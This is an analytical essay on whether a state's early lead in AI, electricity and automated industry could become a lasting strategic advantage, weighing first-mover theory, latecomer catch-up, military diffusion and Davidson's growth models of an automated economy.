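# Would an early lead in AI and energy give a state a lasting strategic advantage?

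## The claim, its terms and the steps it depends on

Some officials, company executives and analysts argue that the first state to combine abundant electricity, large computing capacity and automated industry will gain a lasting lead over its rivals. Automated industry means mines, factories and power plants that machines directed by artificial intelligence (AI) can build and run with little or no human labour. No country has that yet. They reason that the parts reinforce one another: electricity runs the computers, the computers produce better AI, and better AI helps to build more power plants and computers. Most people who make the argument have the United States and China in mind. The Gulf states are also relevant because they have energy and capital but no frontier AI developers, so they give some idea of how much a country can gain from energy without the rest.

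### Who makes the claim

The most official version of the claim, from the White House's own economists, is also the most hedged. The Council of Economic Advisers' *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) takes its title from the period when industrialising countries began to grow much faster than everyone else. If AI turns out to be as transformative as the Industrial Revolution, the economists ask, "should we expect this to lead to a second Great Divergence?" They leave the question open. In the studies they collect, estimates of how much AI could raise the level of GDP range from about 1 percent to 45 percent. They exclude artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical AI that could do all the intellectual work humans can. This exclusion matters because the people who expect a permanent lead mostly expect it to come from AGI or something more capable still. The paper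 is firmer on politics than on economics, and says the administration is already "laying the groundwork for American AI dominance".

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, made a much bolder version of the claim in June 2024. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of *Situational Awareness*, he calls it plausible that "a lead of mere months could be decisive" in developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability. His claim depends on a rapid "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems take over AI research and improve their successors so quickly that only months separate roughly human-level systems from substantially superhuman ones. Elsewhere in the essay he writes of a lead of one, two or three years. Lawfare, a site on law and national security, pointed out that he was also raising money for an investment fund based on the thesis.

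OpenAI has argued the electricity half of the case. Lehane (2025), the company's chief global affairs officer, wrote to the White House science office that China had added 429 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024 against 51 in the United States, and asked for a national target of 100 gigawatts a year to close what he called the "electron gap". On the same day, OpenAI's *Seizing the AI opportunity* (2025) gave the public a shorter version: "Electrons are the new oil." OpenAI needs enormous amounts of electricity and would gain from the faster permits, tax credits and loans that the letter requests, though this doesn't make the figures wrong.

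Small Wars Journal published a more military version of the argument in 2026. In this version, automation cuts production costs, lower costs raise GDP, higher GDP funds mobilisation, and the winner of the AI race can then "shape the global world order".

Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025), in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, call this family of views the "dominance doctrine". They describe it without endorsing it, and point out that it assumes whoever builds the most capable AI can keep it under control. Adherents of the "extinction doctrine" expect equally rapid progress but reject that assumption, so they think no one would win the race. Adherents of the "replacement doctrine" expect AI to take over much human work without giving any one state the means to prevail over all the others.

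### Power, energy and compute

A gigawatt (GW), or one billion watts, is a unit of power, the rate at which electricity flows. OpenAI's *Electrons Are Destiny* (2025) equates one gigawatt with roughly the needs of a small American city. A terawatt-hour (TWh) is a unit of energy, the total amount delivered over time. A plant that runs at one gigawatt for all 8,760 hours of a year delivers 8.76 TWh, but hardly any plant runs at full capacity all year. Solar panels produce nothing at night and many gas plants run only when demand peaks, so two countries that each add 100 GW of capacity may add quite different amounts of energy.

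*Securing Full Stack U.S. Leadership in AI*, from CSIS, a Washington think tank whose research OpenAI supported, includes a high-growth scenario in which the United States adds over 80 GW of data-centre demand by 2030. Those sites would consume well over 400 TWh a year, while California uses around 240 TWh. At full power all year, 80 GW would consume about 700 TWh, so the scenario presumably allows for sites that draw less than their maximum or start up partway through the year.

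A data centre is one or more buildings full of computers, with the cables that connect them and the equipment that cools them. For AI, it does two kinds of work. In training, thousands of chips adjust a model's internal numbers over weeks or months until the model handles its data well. In inference, chips run the finished model to answer questions or carry out tasks. Engineers measure this work in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single step of arithmetic such as a multiplication.

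Compute is the processing capacity available to train and run AI systems. It takes chips and electricity together, and a shortage of either one caps it:

usable compute = speed per chip × the smaller of (chips installed) and (available power ÷ power per chip)

A country with 10 million chips that each need half a kilowatt, including cooling, would need 5 GW to run them all. If the grid can spare only 3 GW, 4 million chips sit idle and buying more of the same chips would add no computing power. Electricity is then the binding constraint, meaning the input whose shortage limits output. If the grid can spare 8 GW, chips are the binding constraint and 3 GW goes unused by AI. In either case, replacing every chip with one that does twice the work on the same power would double computing power.

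A CSIS estimate supports the figure of half a kilowatt. It projects that data-centre expansion will require 80 to 160 million "H100 equivalents" and 40 to 90 GW by 2030. The H100 is an Nvidia chip from 2022 that analysts use as a measuring unit. Dividing the low power figure by the low chip figure, and the high by the high, gives 500 to 560 watts per H100 equivalent. The version of the H100 common in AI data centres can itself draw 700 watts, so the estimate seems to be based on newer chips that do more work per watt.

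### Leads and advantages

A lead can be measured in time or as a ratio, and the two do not always change together. A time lead is the number of months or years a rival needs to reach the leader's current position. A ratio lead is how many times larger the leader's output, computing capacity or arsenal is than the rival's at one moment. The Council of Economic Advisers reports both. It says the United States had about 74 percent of the world's AI computing capacity in May 2025, nearly three times the rest of the world's combined, though the dataset behind this figure covers only 10 to 20 percent of the global total. It also cites a November 2025 Microsoft report in which seven countries had a model among the top 200, and the last of them, Israel, was only 11 months behind the American frontier.

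The two measures are connected by the doubling time, which is how long a growing quantity takes to double. If leader and follower both double every T months and the follower runs L months behind, the leader is ahead by a factor of 2^(L/T). In an economy that grows 3 percent a year, a one-year lead is a factor of only 1.03. The same lead is a factor of 4 if the quantity doubles every six months, and 16 if it doubles every three. The White House's *The Revolution of Artificial Intelligence*, a reworking of the Council's paper, puts the growth of training compute at about fourfold a year since 2010. At that pace, an 11-month lag would mean a factor of about 3.6.

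So people who expect very fast growth have a reason to care about a lead of a few months. But the ratio between leader and follower stays constant while both have the same doubling time. It rises only if the leader grows faster than the follower, or if growth speeds up for both while the leader stays the same number of months ahead.

A strategic advantage is a superiority that lets a state obtain outcomes from other states that it could not otherwise obtain. A lead in AI or energy is not yet such an advantage. Suppose one state has 5,000 nuclear warheads and its neighbour has 50, hidden well enough that at least ten would survive any attack and reach their targets. The larger state demands a province, the smaller one refuses, and the larger state must decide whether the province is worth losing ten of its cities. Another 5,000 warheads would raise the ratio from a hundred to one to two hundred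 to one, but would not change that decision. Only a different sort of capability would, such as a means of finding all 50 warheads beforehand or of shooting down the last ten. The larger state was attempting compellence, the use of threats to make another state change what it is doing. Deterrence aims only to keep another state from acting and requires much less, so the smaller state could achieve it with 50 warheads.

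The most extreme form of strategic advantage is a decisive strategic advantage, a term the philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. *Counter-considerations on AI arms races*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, quotes his definition: technological and other advantages "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". The essay notes that advocates of racing usually use other terms. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, writes of "robust military superiority". EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* says a technology that would have allowed world domination in the year 1000 might not be enough today. It adds that domination may require far more than the power to destroy, perhaps including safety from any present or future attack. A state could also use its AI to gain far smaller advantages, such as winning a border dispute or getting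 better terms of trade.

### The argument in five steps

Advocates differ in which parts of the argument they stress. Set out in full, it has five steps:

1. Abundant energy permits more compute.
2. More compute yields better AI.
3. Better AI expands energy supply and industry, which permits still more compute and closes the loop.
4. Rivals cannot copy, buy or break the result.
5. The resulting superiority yields political or military outcomes.

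Steps 1 to 3 concern whether a lead would grow, step 4 whether it would last, and step 5 whether it would let a state get what it wants from other states.

Step 1 is a claim about what limits computing. CSIS calls physical infrastructure the binding constraint on AI and quick access to electricity "by far the most pressing need". Aschenbrenner likewise expected the largest training clusters to reach the limits of industrial mobilisation before they ran out of chips, and thought that supplying 100 GW of power to a trillion-dollar cluster might be the hardest part. Analysts can test this, at least for the present, by measuring how much spare generating capacity each country has, how long a new data centre waits for a grid connection, and how many advanced chips each country can make or buy.

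Step 2 relies on the "scaling laws", the finding that models improve predictably as developers increase the number of parameters (the model's internal numbers), the amount of training data and the compute. The White House chapter adds that these are observed regularities, which "could someday end". Models also improve through better algorithms, which Aschenbrenner credits in *Situational Awareness* with at least half of AI progress. He thinks the American edge in algorithms could come to match the advantage of having a computing cluster ten or even a hundred times larger. The relevant evidence for this step is how models with different amounts of compute score on the same tests, and how soon developers with less compute catch up.

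The loop in step 3 has weaker and stronger versions. In Lehane's modest version, AI already improves grid modelling, demand forecasts and the design of new energy systems, so more power for AI will in turn make generation more efficient. Amadori and colleagues report a stronger version, in which AI eases its own shortage of compute or energy, perhaps by speeding up the design and production of better chips. Aschenbrenner's is the strongest of the three. He describes robots automating labour and robot factories multiplying, with growth plausibly in the tens of percent a year, until within a decade at most the leader's GDP would "trounce" that of the countries behind. Growth models, including Tom Davidson's, estimate how fast such a loop could run under stated assumptions, and the record of AI in power systems and factories gives an idea of how much of it is already happening.

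Another version of the argument skips step 3. Aschenbrenner suggests that the first superintelligences might be enough on their own, before anyone deployed them widely, for instance by hacking an opponent's forces to shut them down. Step 2 would then lead almost directly to step 5, and energy would matter mainly for building the system.

In step 4, copying covers imitation and theft, buying covers trade in chips and models, and breaking covers sabotage and war. As Amadori and colleagues describe the argument, rivals would fail because once AI does the research, the pace of progress depends on the quality of the AI a state already has, so even a small gap keeps widening. Aschenbrenner does not assume that rivals would fail. He thinks China could build more power capacity than the United States and steal the algorithms, whose essentials a person could pass on "in a one-hour call". He also expects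 a state that is falling behind to be strongly tempted to disable the leader's computing clusters while it still can. In his view, the American lead survives only if the laboratories secure their secrets.

The answer depends heavily on diffusion and chokepoints. Diffusion is the spread of a technology from its first users to others by trade, imitation, migration or theft. A chokepoint is an input that so few suppliers control that they can deny it to others. AI chips complicate the question because they have civilian as well as military uses (they are "dual-use"), so a government that withholds them from a rival's army also withholds them from the rival's hospitals and banks. Several kinds of evidence apply to step 4: theories of first movers and latecomers, histories of earlier technological leads, statistics on how fast technologies have spread, the results of export controls so far, and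 models and war games of how a threatened rival would respond.

For step 5, Aschenbrenner draws on the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and at least matched the American-led coalition in numbers, but it lost the ground war in 100 hours. By his figures, the coalition had 292 dead and lost 31 tanks, while Iraq had 20,000 to 50,000 dead and lost more than 3,000 tanks. He attributes this to a lead of 20 to 30 years in military technology. Superintelligence, he argues, could compress a century of military progress into less than a decade, so a lead of one to three years in AI would open a comparable gap in weapons. He extends the argument to opponents with nuclear arms. He argues that better sensors would find their submarines and mobile launchers, swarms of tiny drones would sabotage their forces on the ground, and robot factories would produce thousands of interceptors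 for every missile, giving the leader the capability that the state with 5,000 warheads lacked.

He prefers an ending without fighting. Once it is clear that the United States will win, it would offer China and others a deal in which it stays out of their affairs and shares the peaceful benefits if they accept nonproliferation and safety rules. No state with superintelligence has yet bargained with one that lacks it, so the evidence on step 5 has to come from similar cases, above all the four years when only the United States had the atomic bomb, from statistics on how often materially stronger states get what they demand, and from bargaining models and war games.

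## Theories of moving first and catching up

Long before anyone asked the question about AI, economists and business scholars were studying whether leads last. Most of their evidence comes from companies, which differ from states. A company that falls behind can go bankrupt or sell itself to a competitor, while a country usually survives to try again. Governments, unlike companies, can also ban exports to a rival or bomb its factories. Still, most of the ways a company stays ahead of its competitors have a counterpart among states.

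### How a first mover stays ahead

*First-Mover Advantages* (Lieberman and Montgomery, 1988) describes three sources of advantage. A pioneer may lead in technology, because it learns by making the product or wins a patent race. It may secure scarce inputs, such as ore deposits, before its rivals do. Its customers may also face switching costs, the time and money it takes to change supplier. For example, AI developers who have written software for Nvidia's chips would have to rewrite some of it to use another maker's chips. *First-Mover (Dis)Advantages* (Lieberman and Montgomery, 1998) also discusses network effects, in which a product becomes more useful to each buyer as more people buy it.

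Learning by doing is the easiest of these to quantify. In many industries, the cost of making one more unit falls by a roughly constant percentage each time the total number of units made to date doubles. If that percentage is 20, a leader that has made eight times as many batteries as its rival is three doublings ahead, so its cost per battery is about 51% of the rival's (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512).

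This assumes that the rival learns only from its own production. In practice engineers change jobs, suppliers sell the same machines to both sides, and the rival can buy a battery and take it apart. Let s be the share of the leader's experience that the rival can use. If the rival has made 1 unit and the leader 8, the rival's effective experience is 1 + 8s, and

leader's cost ÷ rival's cost = 0.8^d, where d = log₂(8 ÷ (1 + 8s))

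| Share of the leader's experience that the rival can use | Rival's effective experience | Leader's cost when the rival pays $100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | $51 |
| One tenth | 1.8 | $62 |
| One quarter | 3 | $73 |
| One half | 5 | $86 |
| Seven eighths | 8 | $100 |

A little leakage does a lot. A rival that can use a quarter of the leader's experience closes almost half of the cost gap.

The gap can also shrink without leakage. If both sides produce equal amounts from now on, their totals will be 16 and 9 after each has made another 8 units, and the leader's cost will have gone from 51 to 83 percent of the rival's. To keep the original percentage gap, the leader must keep producing eight times as much as the rival. Even then, the gap in dollars narrows because both sides' costs are falling.

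How much knowledge leaks to rivals varies by industry. In a 2012 handbook chapter, *First-mover/pioneer strategies*, Lieberman and Montgomery cite Lieberman's study of 39 chemical processing industries. Learning curves were steep, but process knowledge spread well enough for latecomers to enter. In AI, leakage probably differs between chips and algorithms. Much of what a chipmaker learns is in the settings of its machines and the habits of its engineers, which a rival can't easily copy. Algorithms are easier to take, as Aschenbrenner concedes.

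### Increasing returns and lock-in

Learning by doing lowers the leader's costs. In *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989), the economist W. Brian Arthur showed that a similar effect among buyers can decide which technology wins a whole market. In his model, two technologies compete for users who arrive one at a time, and each technology improves as more people adopt it. *Path Dependence*, Puffert's overview of this research, gives a numerical version. Half of the users prefer technology A and half prefer B. A user's preferred technology starts with a payoff of 10 and the other with 8, and each technology gains one point for every ten people who have adopted it.

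At first everyone picks their favourite, so the market shares drift at random. Once A is more than 20 adoptions ahead, it is the better choice even for people who started out preferring B, so everyone who arrives after that picks A and B never recovers. On average it takes about 400 adoptions for one side to get that far ahead (a random walk needs about n² steps to get n steps from its start), and nobody can predict which side it will be.

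Some technologies instead become less attractive the more they are used. Arthur (1983) also analysed this case in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, an earlier version of the article. If both technologies are like this, the one that has fallen behind becomes attractive again, and the two share the market. His example was hydropower, which gets more expensive as suitable dam sites run out. Electricity supply in general is partly like this, because sites, fuel and cooling water become scarcer as a country builds more. But the costs of manufacturing solar panels or turbines fall with experience.

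One problem with using Arthur's model to predict a lasting lead for a state is that it explains why a technology stays dominant, and assumes that the technology is open to anyone. Puffert's main example is railway gauge, the width between the rails. The British engineer George Stephenson built his railways with a gauge of 4 feet 8½ inches because he had worked with it on coal tramways near Newcastle. More than half of the world's railway routes use that gauge today, although many engineers think it is too narrow. Britain still lost its lead in railways long ago.

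Lock-in helps a particular country only if someone there owns or controls the technology, and in that case rivals can fight back. In a second version of Arthur's model, technology A offers its first user a payoff of 10 and B offers 4, but B improves three times as fast and would be better for everyone after 30 adoptions. Each newcomer compares today's payoffs and chooses A, so nobody adopts B. The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis objected that B's owner could sell it below cost until enough people used it, then raise the price. Puffert replies that this works only if the owner knows in advance that B will turn out better, and with new technologies people often don't know. The objection is stronger when states compete, because a government can subsidise its chipmakers for decades without making a profit and can order its agencies to buy from them.

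A follower can even use network effects to overtake the pioneer. Sony released its Betamax video recorder before JVC released VHS, but VHS won the market. According to Puffert, JVC shared its design with several large competitors and offered a longer playing time, while Sony went ahead without major partners. VHS pulled ahead early, and video shops later stocked more films for it because more people owned it. An AI developer that lets anyone download its models is making a bet similar to JVC's.

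### What happened to companies that moved first

Pioneering companies have a poor record. In 1993 Peter Golder and Gerard Tellis used old books and periodicals to identify the first company in each of 36 product categories. Lieberman and Montgomery report that 47 percent of these pioneers had failed, and that the median pioneer had led its market for only five years. Among companies that led the market early on but were not necessarily first, only 8 percent failed. Earlier researchers had mostly relied on databases that left out failed companies and let companies describe themselves as pioneers. Lieberman and Montgomery dispute some of Golder and Tellis's classifications, such as counting Xerox as a latecomer to copying machines when it was arguably the pioneer of plain-paper copiers.

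Whether a study finds a first-mover advantage depends heavily on its method. Pieter VanderWerf and John Mahon examined 90 tests from 22 studies for four questionable practices, including judging success by market share and picking industries where pioneers were likely to do well. A test that used all four had a 99 percent chance of finding an advantage, compared with 8 percent for a test that used none. William Boulding and Markus Christen found that pioneers earned higher profits than followers for the first 12 to 14 years and lower profits after that. In 2026 Lieberman told the UCLA Anderson Review that "on balance, first-movers don't do well" (*How First-Mover Advantage, Once Unquestioned, Lost Its Grip*).

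A pioneer's success seems to depend a lot on the speed of change. Fernando Suarez and Gianvito Lanzolla concluded from their models that pioneers have the best chances when both the market and the technology develop slowly. A later study of European mobile phone companies fits this conclusion. It found that the pioneers of second-generation networks lost their advantage in market share and profit when the third generation arrived. This is a problem for people who expect a lasting lead from AI, because they also expect AI to change extremely fast.

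Samsung illustrates how an early lead can last. It was first with several successive generations of memory chips. According to Lieberman and Montgomery's 2012 chapter, it earned high profits at the start of each generation, before competitors arrived, and spent them on getting to the next one first. An AI lead might last in the same way if each generation of AI helped its owner build the next. However, Samsung's history also shows that leaders can be overtaken, since it entered the memory business after American and Japanese companies and passed them.

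Ron Adner and Rahul Kapoor studied the makers of lithography tools, the machines that print circuits onto chips. They found that companies that were first to release a new generation of tools did badly when the masks and chemicals the tools needed from other companies weren't ready. A state with the best AI but without the electricity to run it or factories that can use it may likewise have to wait while its rivals catch up.

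First-mover theory therefore makes different predictions for chips, AI models, electricity and automated factories. A lead in chips should last longest, because experience matters, very few companies supply the key machines, and customers find it hard to switch. A lead in AI models should be short unless the models speed up the development of their successors, since competitors learn quickly and users can easily switch models. In electricity, a country can occupy the best sites first, but anyone with money can buy most kinds of generating equipment. Automated factories would gain a lot from experience, so a leader could build up a large cost advantage, but it would lose some of that advantage each time it sold its machines abroad.

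### The advantages of coming second

Copying is usually cheaper than inventing. The economist Edwin Mansfield, as summarised by Lieberman and Montgomery, found that imitators could duplicate patented innovations for about 65 percent of what the pioneer had spent, and that they duplicated 60 percent of the innovations within four years. A follower can wait to see which design works while the pioneer pays for the experiments that fail. Competitors have also become faster to enter. Across 46 major product innovations, the average time before a competitor entered fell from nearly 33 years at the start of the twentieth century to 3.4 years between 1967 and 1986.

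The economic historian Alexander Gerschenkron applied a similar idea to whole countries in a 1952 essay, *Economic Backwardness in Historical Perspective*. He argued that a country that industrialises late can import machinery that took others generations to develop, so it can grow faster than the pioneers did. Nineteenth-century Germany and Russia went straight to large, modern plants in heavy industry. They lacked the private capital that had built up in Britain, so they needed new ways to pay for these plants. In Germany the big banks provided much of the money, and in Russia, which was further behind, the state did.

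Most poor countries have not caught up, which is a difficulty for Gerschenkron's theory. He would answer that backwardness gives a country only an opportunity, which it can use if it finds substitutes for what it lacks. Moses Abramovitz later stated the condition more explicitly, arguing that a country catches up quickly when it is behind in technology but has the education and institutions to absorb what others have invented. China meets that description much better than most countries that have tried to catch up.

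Gerschenkron's argument also assumes that the leader will sell its technology. Britain banned the export of many kinds of machinery until 1843, but smugglers and emigrating mechanics got around the ban. Whether a government can restrict advanced chips more effectively is a question for step 4 of the argument. If it can, backwardness is a smaller advantage in chips than in electricity, where a latecomer can buy or build the newest equipment. A latecomer should also do well in AI models, because they are easy to imitate. In automated industry, a country that is still building its factories could design them for robots from the start, provided it can get the robots.

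Latecomers also have no old equipment to work around. In 1915 the economist Thorstein Veblen complained about Britain's "silly little bobtailed" coal wagons, which were too small to be efficient but fitted the country's existing tracks and terminals. Puffert describes a later estimate by Peter Scott that larger modern wagons would have cut railway operating costs by about 56 percent. But mines and other businesses owned many of the wagons, and the railways would have saved little until most wagons were replaced. The small wagons stayed in use until the state took over both the mines and the railways after the Second World War.

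In AI, this kind of burden should affect power grids more than computing. Transmission lines and power stations last for decades and have to work together, so an old grid constrains what a country can add to it. Companies replace AI chips within a few years anyway, so an early leader in chips can renew most of its stock while a rival is building its first, and faces little of the disadvantage that Britain had with its wagons.

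### Horowitz: money and organisation

Research on companies and industrial latecomers leaves out armed forces, which matter more for the last step of the argument. In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), the political scientist Michael Horowitz asks why some states adopt military innovations and others don't. His "adoption-capacity theory" has two variables. One is financial intensity, or how much each unit costs and whether civilian industry already makes the underlying technology. The other is organisational capital, a military's ability to change how it recruits, trains and fights.

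How an innovation spreads depends on how much money and how much reorganisation it requires. Nuclear weapons were extremely expensive but did not require armed forces to reorganise much, so states with enough money could adopt them. Aircraft carriers required both money and a new way of running a navy. Britain pioneered them during the First World War, but by the Second the American and Japanese navies had gone further in making carriers their main striking force. Very few other countries have managed to operate large carriers. Suicide bombing, which Horowitz includes as an innovation by non-state groups, costs little but requires a group to change how it works. Newer groups such as Hezbollah adopted it, while older ones with settled habits, such as the Provisional IRA, did not.

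The harder an innovation is to adopt, the longer its first user keeps the advantage. A dominant state benefits most from an expensive innovation that suits its existing forces. A cheap innovation that requires reorganisation is dangerous for it, because a smaller or younger rival may adapt faster.

On this theory, a lead in electricity gives little military protection, since any rich state can build power stations without changing its army. Chips are expensive, but civilian customers pay for most of their development, so they should spread to wealthy states that can find a seller. AI models should worry an established military power most, because copying a trained model costs little and the hard part is rebuilding an army's planning and command around it. The country that invents the best model may not be the first to do this. Automated industry would require a lot of both money and reorganisation,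 so few states should adopt it, and the first should gain the longest lead.

Critics can object that organisational capital is hard to observe before a war. If an analyst infers it from success, the theory becomes circular. Horowitz tries to avoid this with indicators that analysts can check in advance, such as how much a military spends on experimentation, how old it is, and how broadly it defines its main task. These measures are rough, but they make the theory testable. He may also underrate technical difficulty. Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli argue that complex modern weapons have become much harder to copy, even for rich states.

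### Ding: spreading a technology through the economy

In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), Jeffrey Ding, another political scientist, argues that a country's economic power over decades depends more on spreading general-purpose technologies than on being first in the most important new industries. He calls the opposing view leading-sector theory, and a review in the IMF's magazine (2024) associates it with historians such as Paul Kennedy. General-purpose technologies, such as electricity or the computer, keep improving, find uses almost everywhere and prompt further inventions in the industries that adopt them. In Ding's account, they raise productivity across an economy only after decades of diffusion. The country that spreads them most widely wins, and its success depends heavily on how many ordinary engineers it trains. Drezner (2025), in a *Book Review Roundtable* on the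 book, describes the test as whether a country's institutions are flexible enough to spread innovations across most sectors.

Ding supports this with three industrial revolutions:

- In Britain's rise during the early nineteenth century, the usual explanation gives first place to cotton textiles. Ding stresses machinery made of iron, which spread through many trades. France had excellent scientific schools, but Britain had more mechanics who could build, adapt and repair machines.
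- Before the First World War, Germany led the world in chemicals, yet it was the United States that replaced Britain as the leading economy. Ding's explanation is that American manufacturers spread machine tools and interchangeable parts from one industry to another, and that American colleges and professional associations trained large numbers of mechanical engineers.
- In the late twentieth century, Japan took the lead in consumer electronics and important parts of the semiconductor industry, and many Americans expected it to overtake the United States. It never did. The Foundation for American Innovation's *From Laboratory to Hegemony*, a review of the book, gives Ding's reason: American employers put computers to use more widely, and the country had many more people trained in software and computer science.

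If Ding is right, a few months' lead in AI models matters very little, because rivals have decades to adopt them. A state needs access to good chips but does not have to dominate the industry that makes them, as Japan's experience suggests. Abundant electricity helps to the extent that it lets ordinary companies afford to run AI. Lasting differences should appear in automated industry, since automation there would mean that AI had already spread through the economy. Ding has also argued that China is better at producing innovations than at spreading them, which would make it a weaker competitor than its share of patents or scientific papers suggests.

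Ding has only three cases, and other explanations fit them. The United States before 1914 had a huge domestic market and plenty of raw materials, and Japan's property and stock markets collapsed around 1990. Ding defends his account by tracing the process within each case, checking whether productivity grew across many industries and whether the timing fits a slow spread of technology. This makes his account more convincing, but it can't rule out the effect of Japan's financial crash, which came at the same time.

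The more serious objection for a lead in AI is that AI might itself do the work of engineers, programmers and technicians. In all three of Ding's cases, diffusion was slow partly because people had to learn new skills. AI that could do this work would remove that delay, and the country with the best AI could then spread it through its economy within years. Ding's theory would still explain delays caused by companies that refuse to change, slow regulators and equipment that no one has replaced yet. The advantage would also depend on who else had such AI, because a rival that copied or stole a similar system would no longer need a generation to train its own engineers.

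## Growth models of an automated economy

Theories about first movers and latecomers describe economies in which people do most of the work and output takes decades to double. A fully automated economy might behave differently because it could manufacture its own workers. No such economy exists, so researchers have to use models to estimate how fast it would grow. Whether one state would pull away from another also depends on whether growth would settle at a constant rate or keep accelerating.

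### Why accelerating growth widens a lead

Exponential growth is growth at a constant rate. If a leader and a follower both grow exponentially at the same rate, the ratio between the sizes of their economies stays constant.

Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, an organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, thinks that growth would accelerate once AI and robots can do all the work people do. He gives his reasons in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). At present a country can use extra output to buy more machines, but it can't use it to buy more people. If robots and AI systems could replace people, more output would buy more labour, which would produce more output, and some of the new labour could work on better technology. The growth rate itself would then keep rising, a pattern called superexponential growth. Davidson models it with this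 equation:

Y(t) = Y₀ ÷ (1 − kY₀t)

Y₀ is a country's output at the start, t is the number of years since then, and k is a constant. A country that follows the equation grows at a rate of k times its current output, so its growth rate doubles when its output doubles. Suppose k is 0.05 and the leader starts with an output of 2, while the follower starts with 1. The leader grows 10 percent a year at first and the follower 5 percent.

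| Year | Leader's output | Follower's output | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 5 | 4 | 1.3 | 3 |
| 8 | 10 | 1.7 | 6 |
| 9 | 20 | 1.8 | 11 |
| 9.9 | 200 | 2.0 | 101 |

The follower stays ten years behind, even as the ratio of the leader's output to its own grows enormously. It reaches an output of 2 in year 10, a level the leader had in year 0, and it would reach 20 in year 19.

The equation gives the leader infinite output in year 10, which is impossible, so it can only describe a period before growth reaches some limit. Davidson thinks one country would have almost everything only if output doubled every couple of years. In his example, the leader's economy is 50 percent larger than the follower's and both grow 3 percent a year, which puts the leader about 14 years ahead. If both later speed up until they double every two years, a 14-year lead amounts to seven doublings, which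 makes the leader's economy 128 times as large as the follower's.

This result depends on technology improving. Robots that build identical robots multiply at a constant rate, so their number grows exponentially and the ratio between leader and follower stays the same. The rate rises only if each generation of robots is cheaper or quicker to build than the last. A follower that can copy those improvements also grows faster.

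### Four objections to one country outgrowing the rest

Davidson considers four objections, beginning with trade. His equation treats each country as if it were alone, but countries that trade with each other grow together, so the relevant size is that of the whole trading bloc. The United States produces about 25 percent of world output. If every country got advanced AI at the same time, those producing the other 75 percent could trade among themselves and outgrow the United States. Davidson concludes that a country or bloc needs more than half of world output to outgrow the rest of the world.

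He thinks the leader in AI could get that much. Britain's share of world output rose from about 1 percent in 1500 to 8 percent in 1900. If American output grew eightfold relative to everyone else's, the United States would have a little over 70 percent of the total. The same relative growth would give China two thirds. By his figures, America and its allies already have just over half, but only if the bloc includes the EU, Japan, Britain, Canada and Australia. The British comparison is weak because Britain's rise took four centuries, and an AI leader would have to make the same gain before its rivals caught up.

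The next objection is that no country is self-sufficient. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest features on advanced chips, and a country that lost access to them would have to repeat decades of ASML's work. Davidson replies that a country with more than half of world output might accept a temporary loss. If trade collapsed and every country's output fell to a third of its previous level, that country would still produce more than half of the world's output. At very high growth rates, it would soon make up the lost output. It could also threaten to stop trading in order to get a favourable deal, or separate its economy from the others gradually.

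The reply assumes that everyone loses the same share of output. Suppose the leader has 60 percent of world output and the rest have 40. If the leader loses two thirds of its output and the others lose one third, the leader has 20 left and the others have about 27. The others are then on course to outgrow the leader. An American AI leader that depends on Dutch machines and Taiwanese chip factories could well lose more than its rivals.

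Davidson takes the objection about copying most seriously. In 2024 OpenAI announced o1, a model that works through a problem at length before answering, and published a graph showing how its scores rose with computing power. Davidson thinks the announcement alone made similar systems much easier to build, and the Chinese company DeepSeek soon released one. Foreign companies can also train their own AI on the answers of a model they pay to use, or take apart a robot they have bought. To prevent this, the American government would have to block many profitable sales by American companies, and the companies would resist.

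Most of the world's factories and manual workers are also outside the United States. In Davidson's example, American AI companies earn money by directing workers in German factories to build robots. Those robots then build the next generation in Germany. American companies might own some of the factories and collect much of the profit, but the German government could tax them, and German engineers could study how everything works.

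People who expect a faster transition can reasonably reply that copying takes time, because someone has to obtain the product, work out how it was made and set up a factory. If this takes a year and the leader's technology doubles in performance every year, the copy is one doubling behind. If performance doubles every month, the copy is twelve doublings behind, a factor of about 4,000. Spying would also be harder once AI systems did most of the research, because there would be fewer people to recruit.

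But the follower would have AI too. If AI can speed up invention a hundredfold, it should speed up copying by a similar amount, since copying starts from a working example. How fast the follower can copy therefore depends on how good its own AI is. A follower six months behind might copy far too slowly while AI is improving rapidly, then catch up in AI once progress slows. It would then have time to build its own robot factories and power stations if the leader still needed years to build them, but probably not if the leader needed only months.

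The last objection is that a bloc would set a dangerous precedent by outgrowing everyone else. If a hundred people have equal shares of the economy, 51 of them could form a bloc and outgrow the other 49. Then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the remaining 25, and so on. Anyone who foresaw this might refuse to join the first bloc. Davidson answers that people sometimes take such risks, that a shared ideology could hold a bloc together, and that AI might help its members make binding promises. The risk is smaller for a single country, because its government can stop half the economy from breaking away.

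He tentatively concludes that the leading country or bloc could outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a large and well-coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. He thinks it most likely that the United States and its allies would do this by extending their existing controls on chip exports, but he is unsure whether they would succeed. A small group that seized power in the leading country might also make the effort. He deliberately leaves out war, so his conclusion assumes that the countries falling behind don't attack.

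### Making a lead permanent in space

Growth on one planet has to stop eventually. Davidson expects that a leader that reached the limits of technology would stop growing and others would catch up, unless the leader had taken a resource they could no longer get. He suggests that this could be energy from space. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that controlled most of the rest would have vastly more energy than all the others.

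Whether this would increase a lead or only preserve it depends on how countries divide the resources. A country with 90 percent of world output might claim 90 percent of the solar system's energy, which would make a temporary advantage permanent without making it larger. A country with 60 percent would increase its lead only if the first country to arrive could take much more than its share of world output. Davidson thinks this is plausible but doesn't try to settle the question. Rivals would have a strong reason to object in advance, and it isn't clear how a leader could keep them out of something as large as the solar system without using force.

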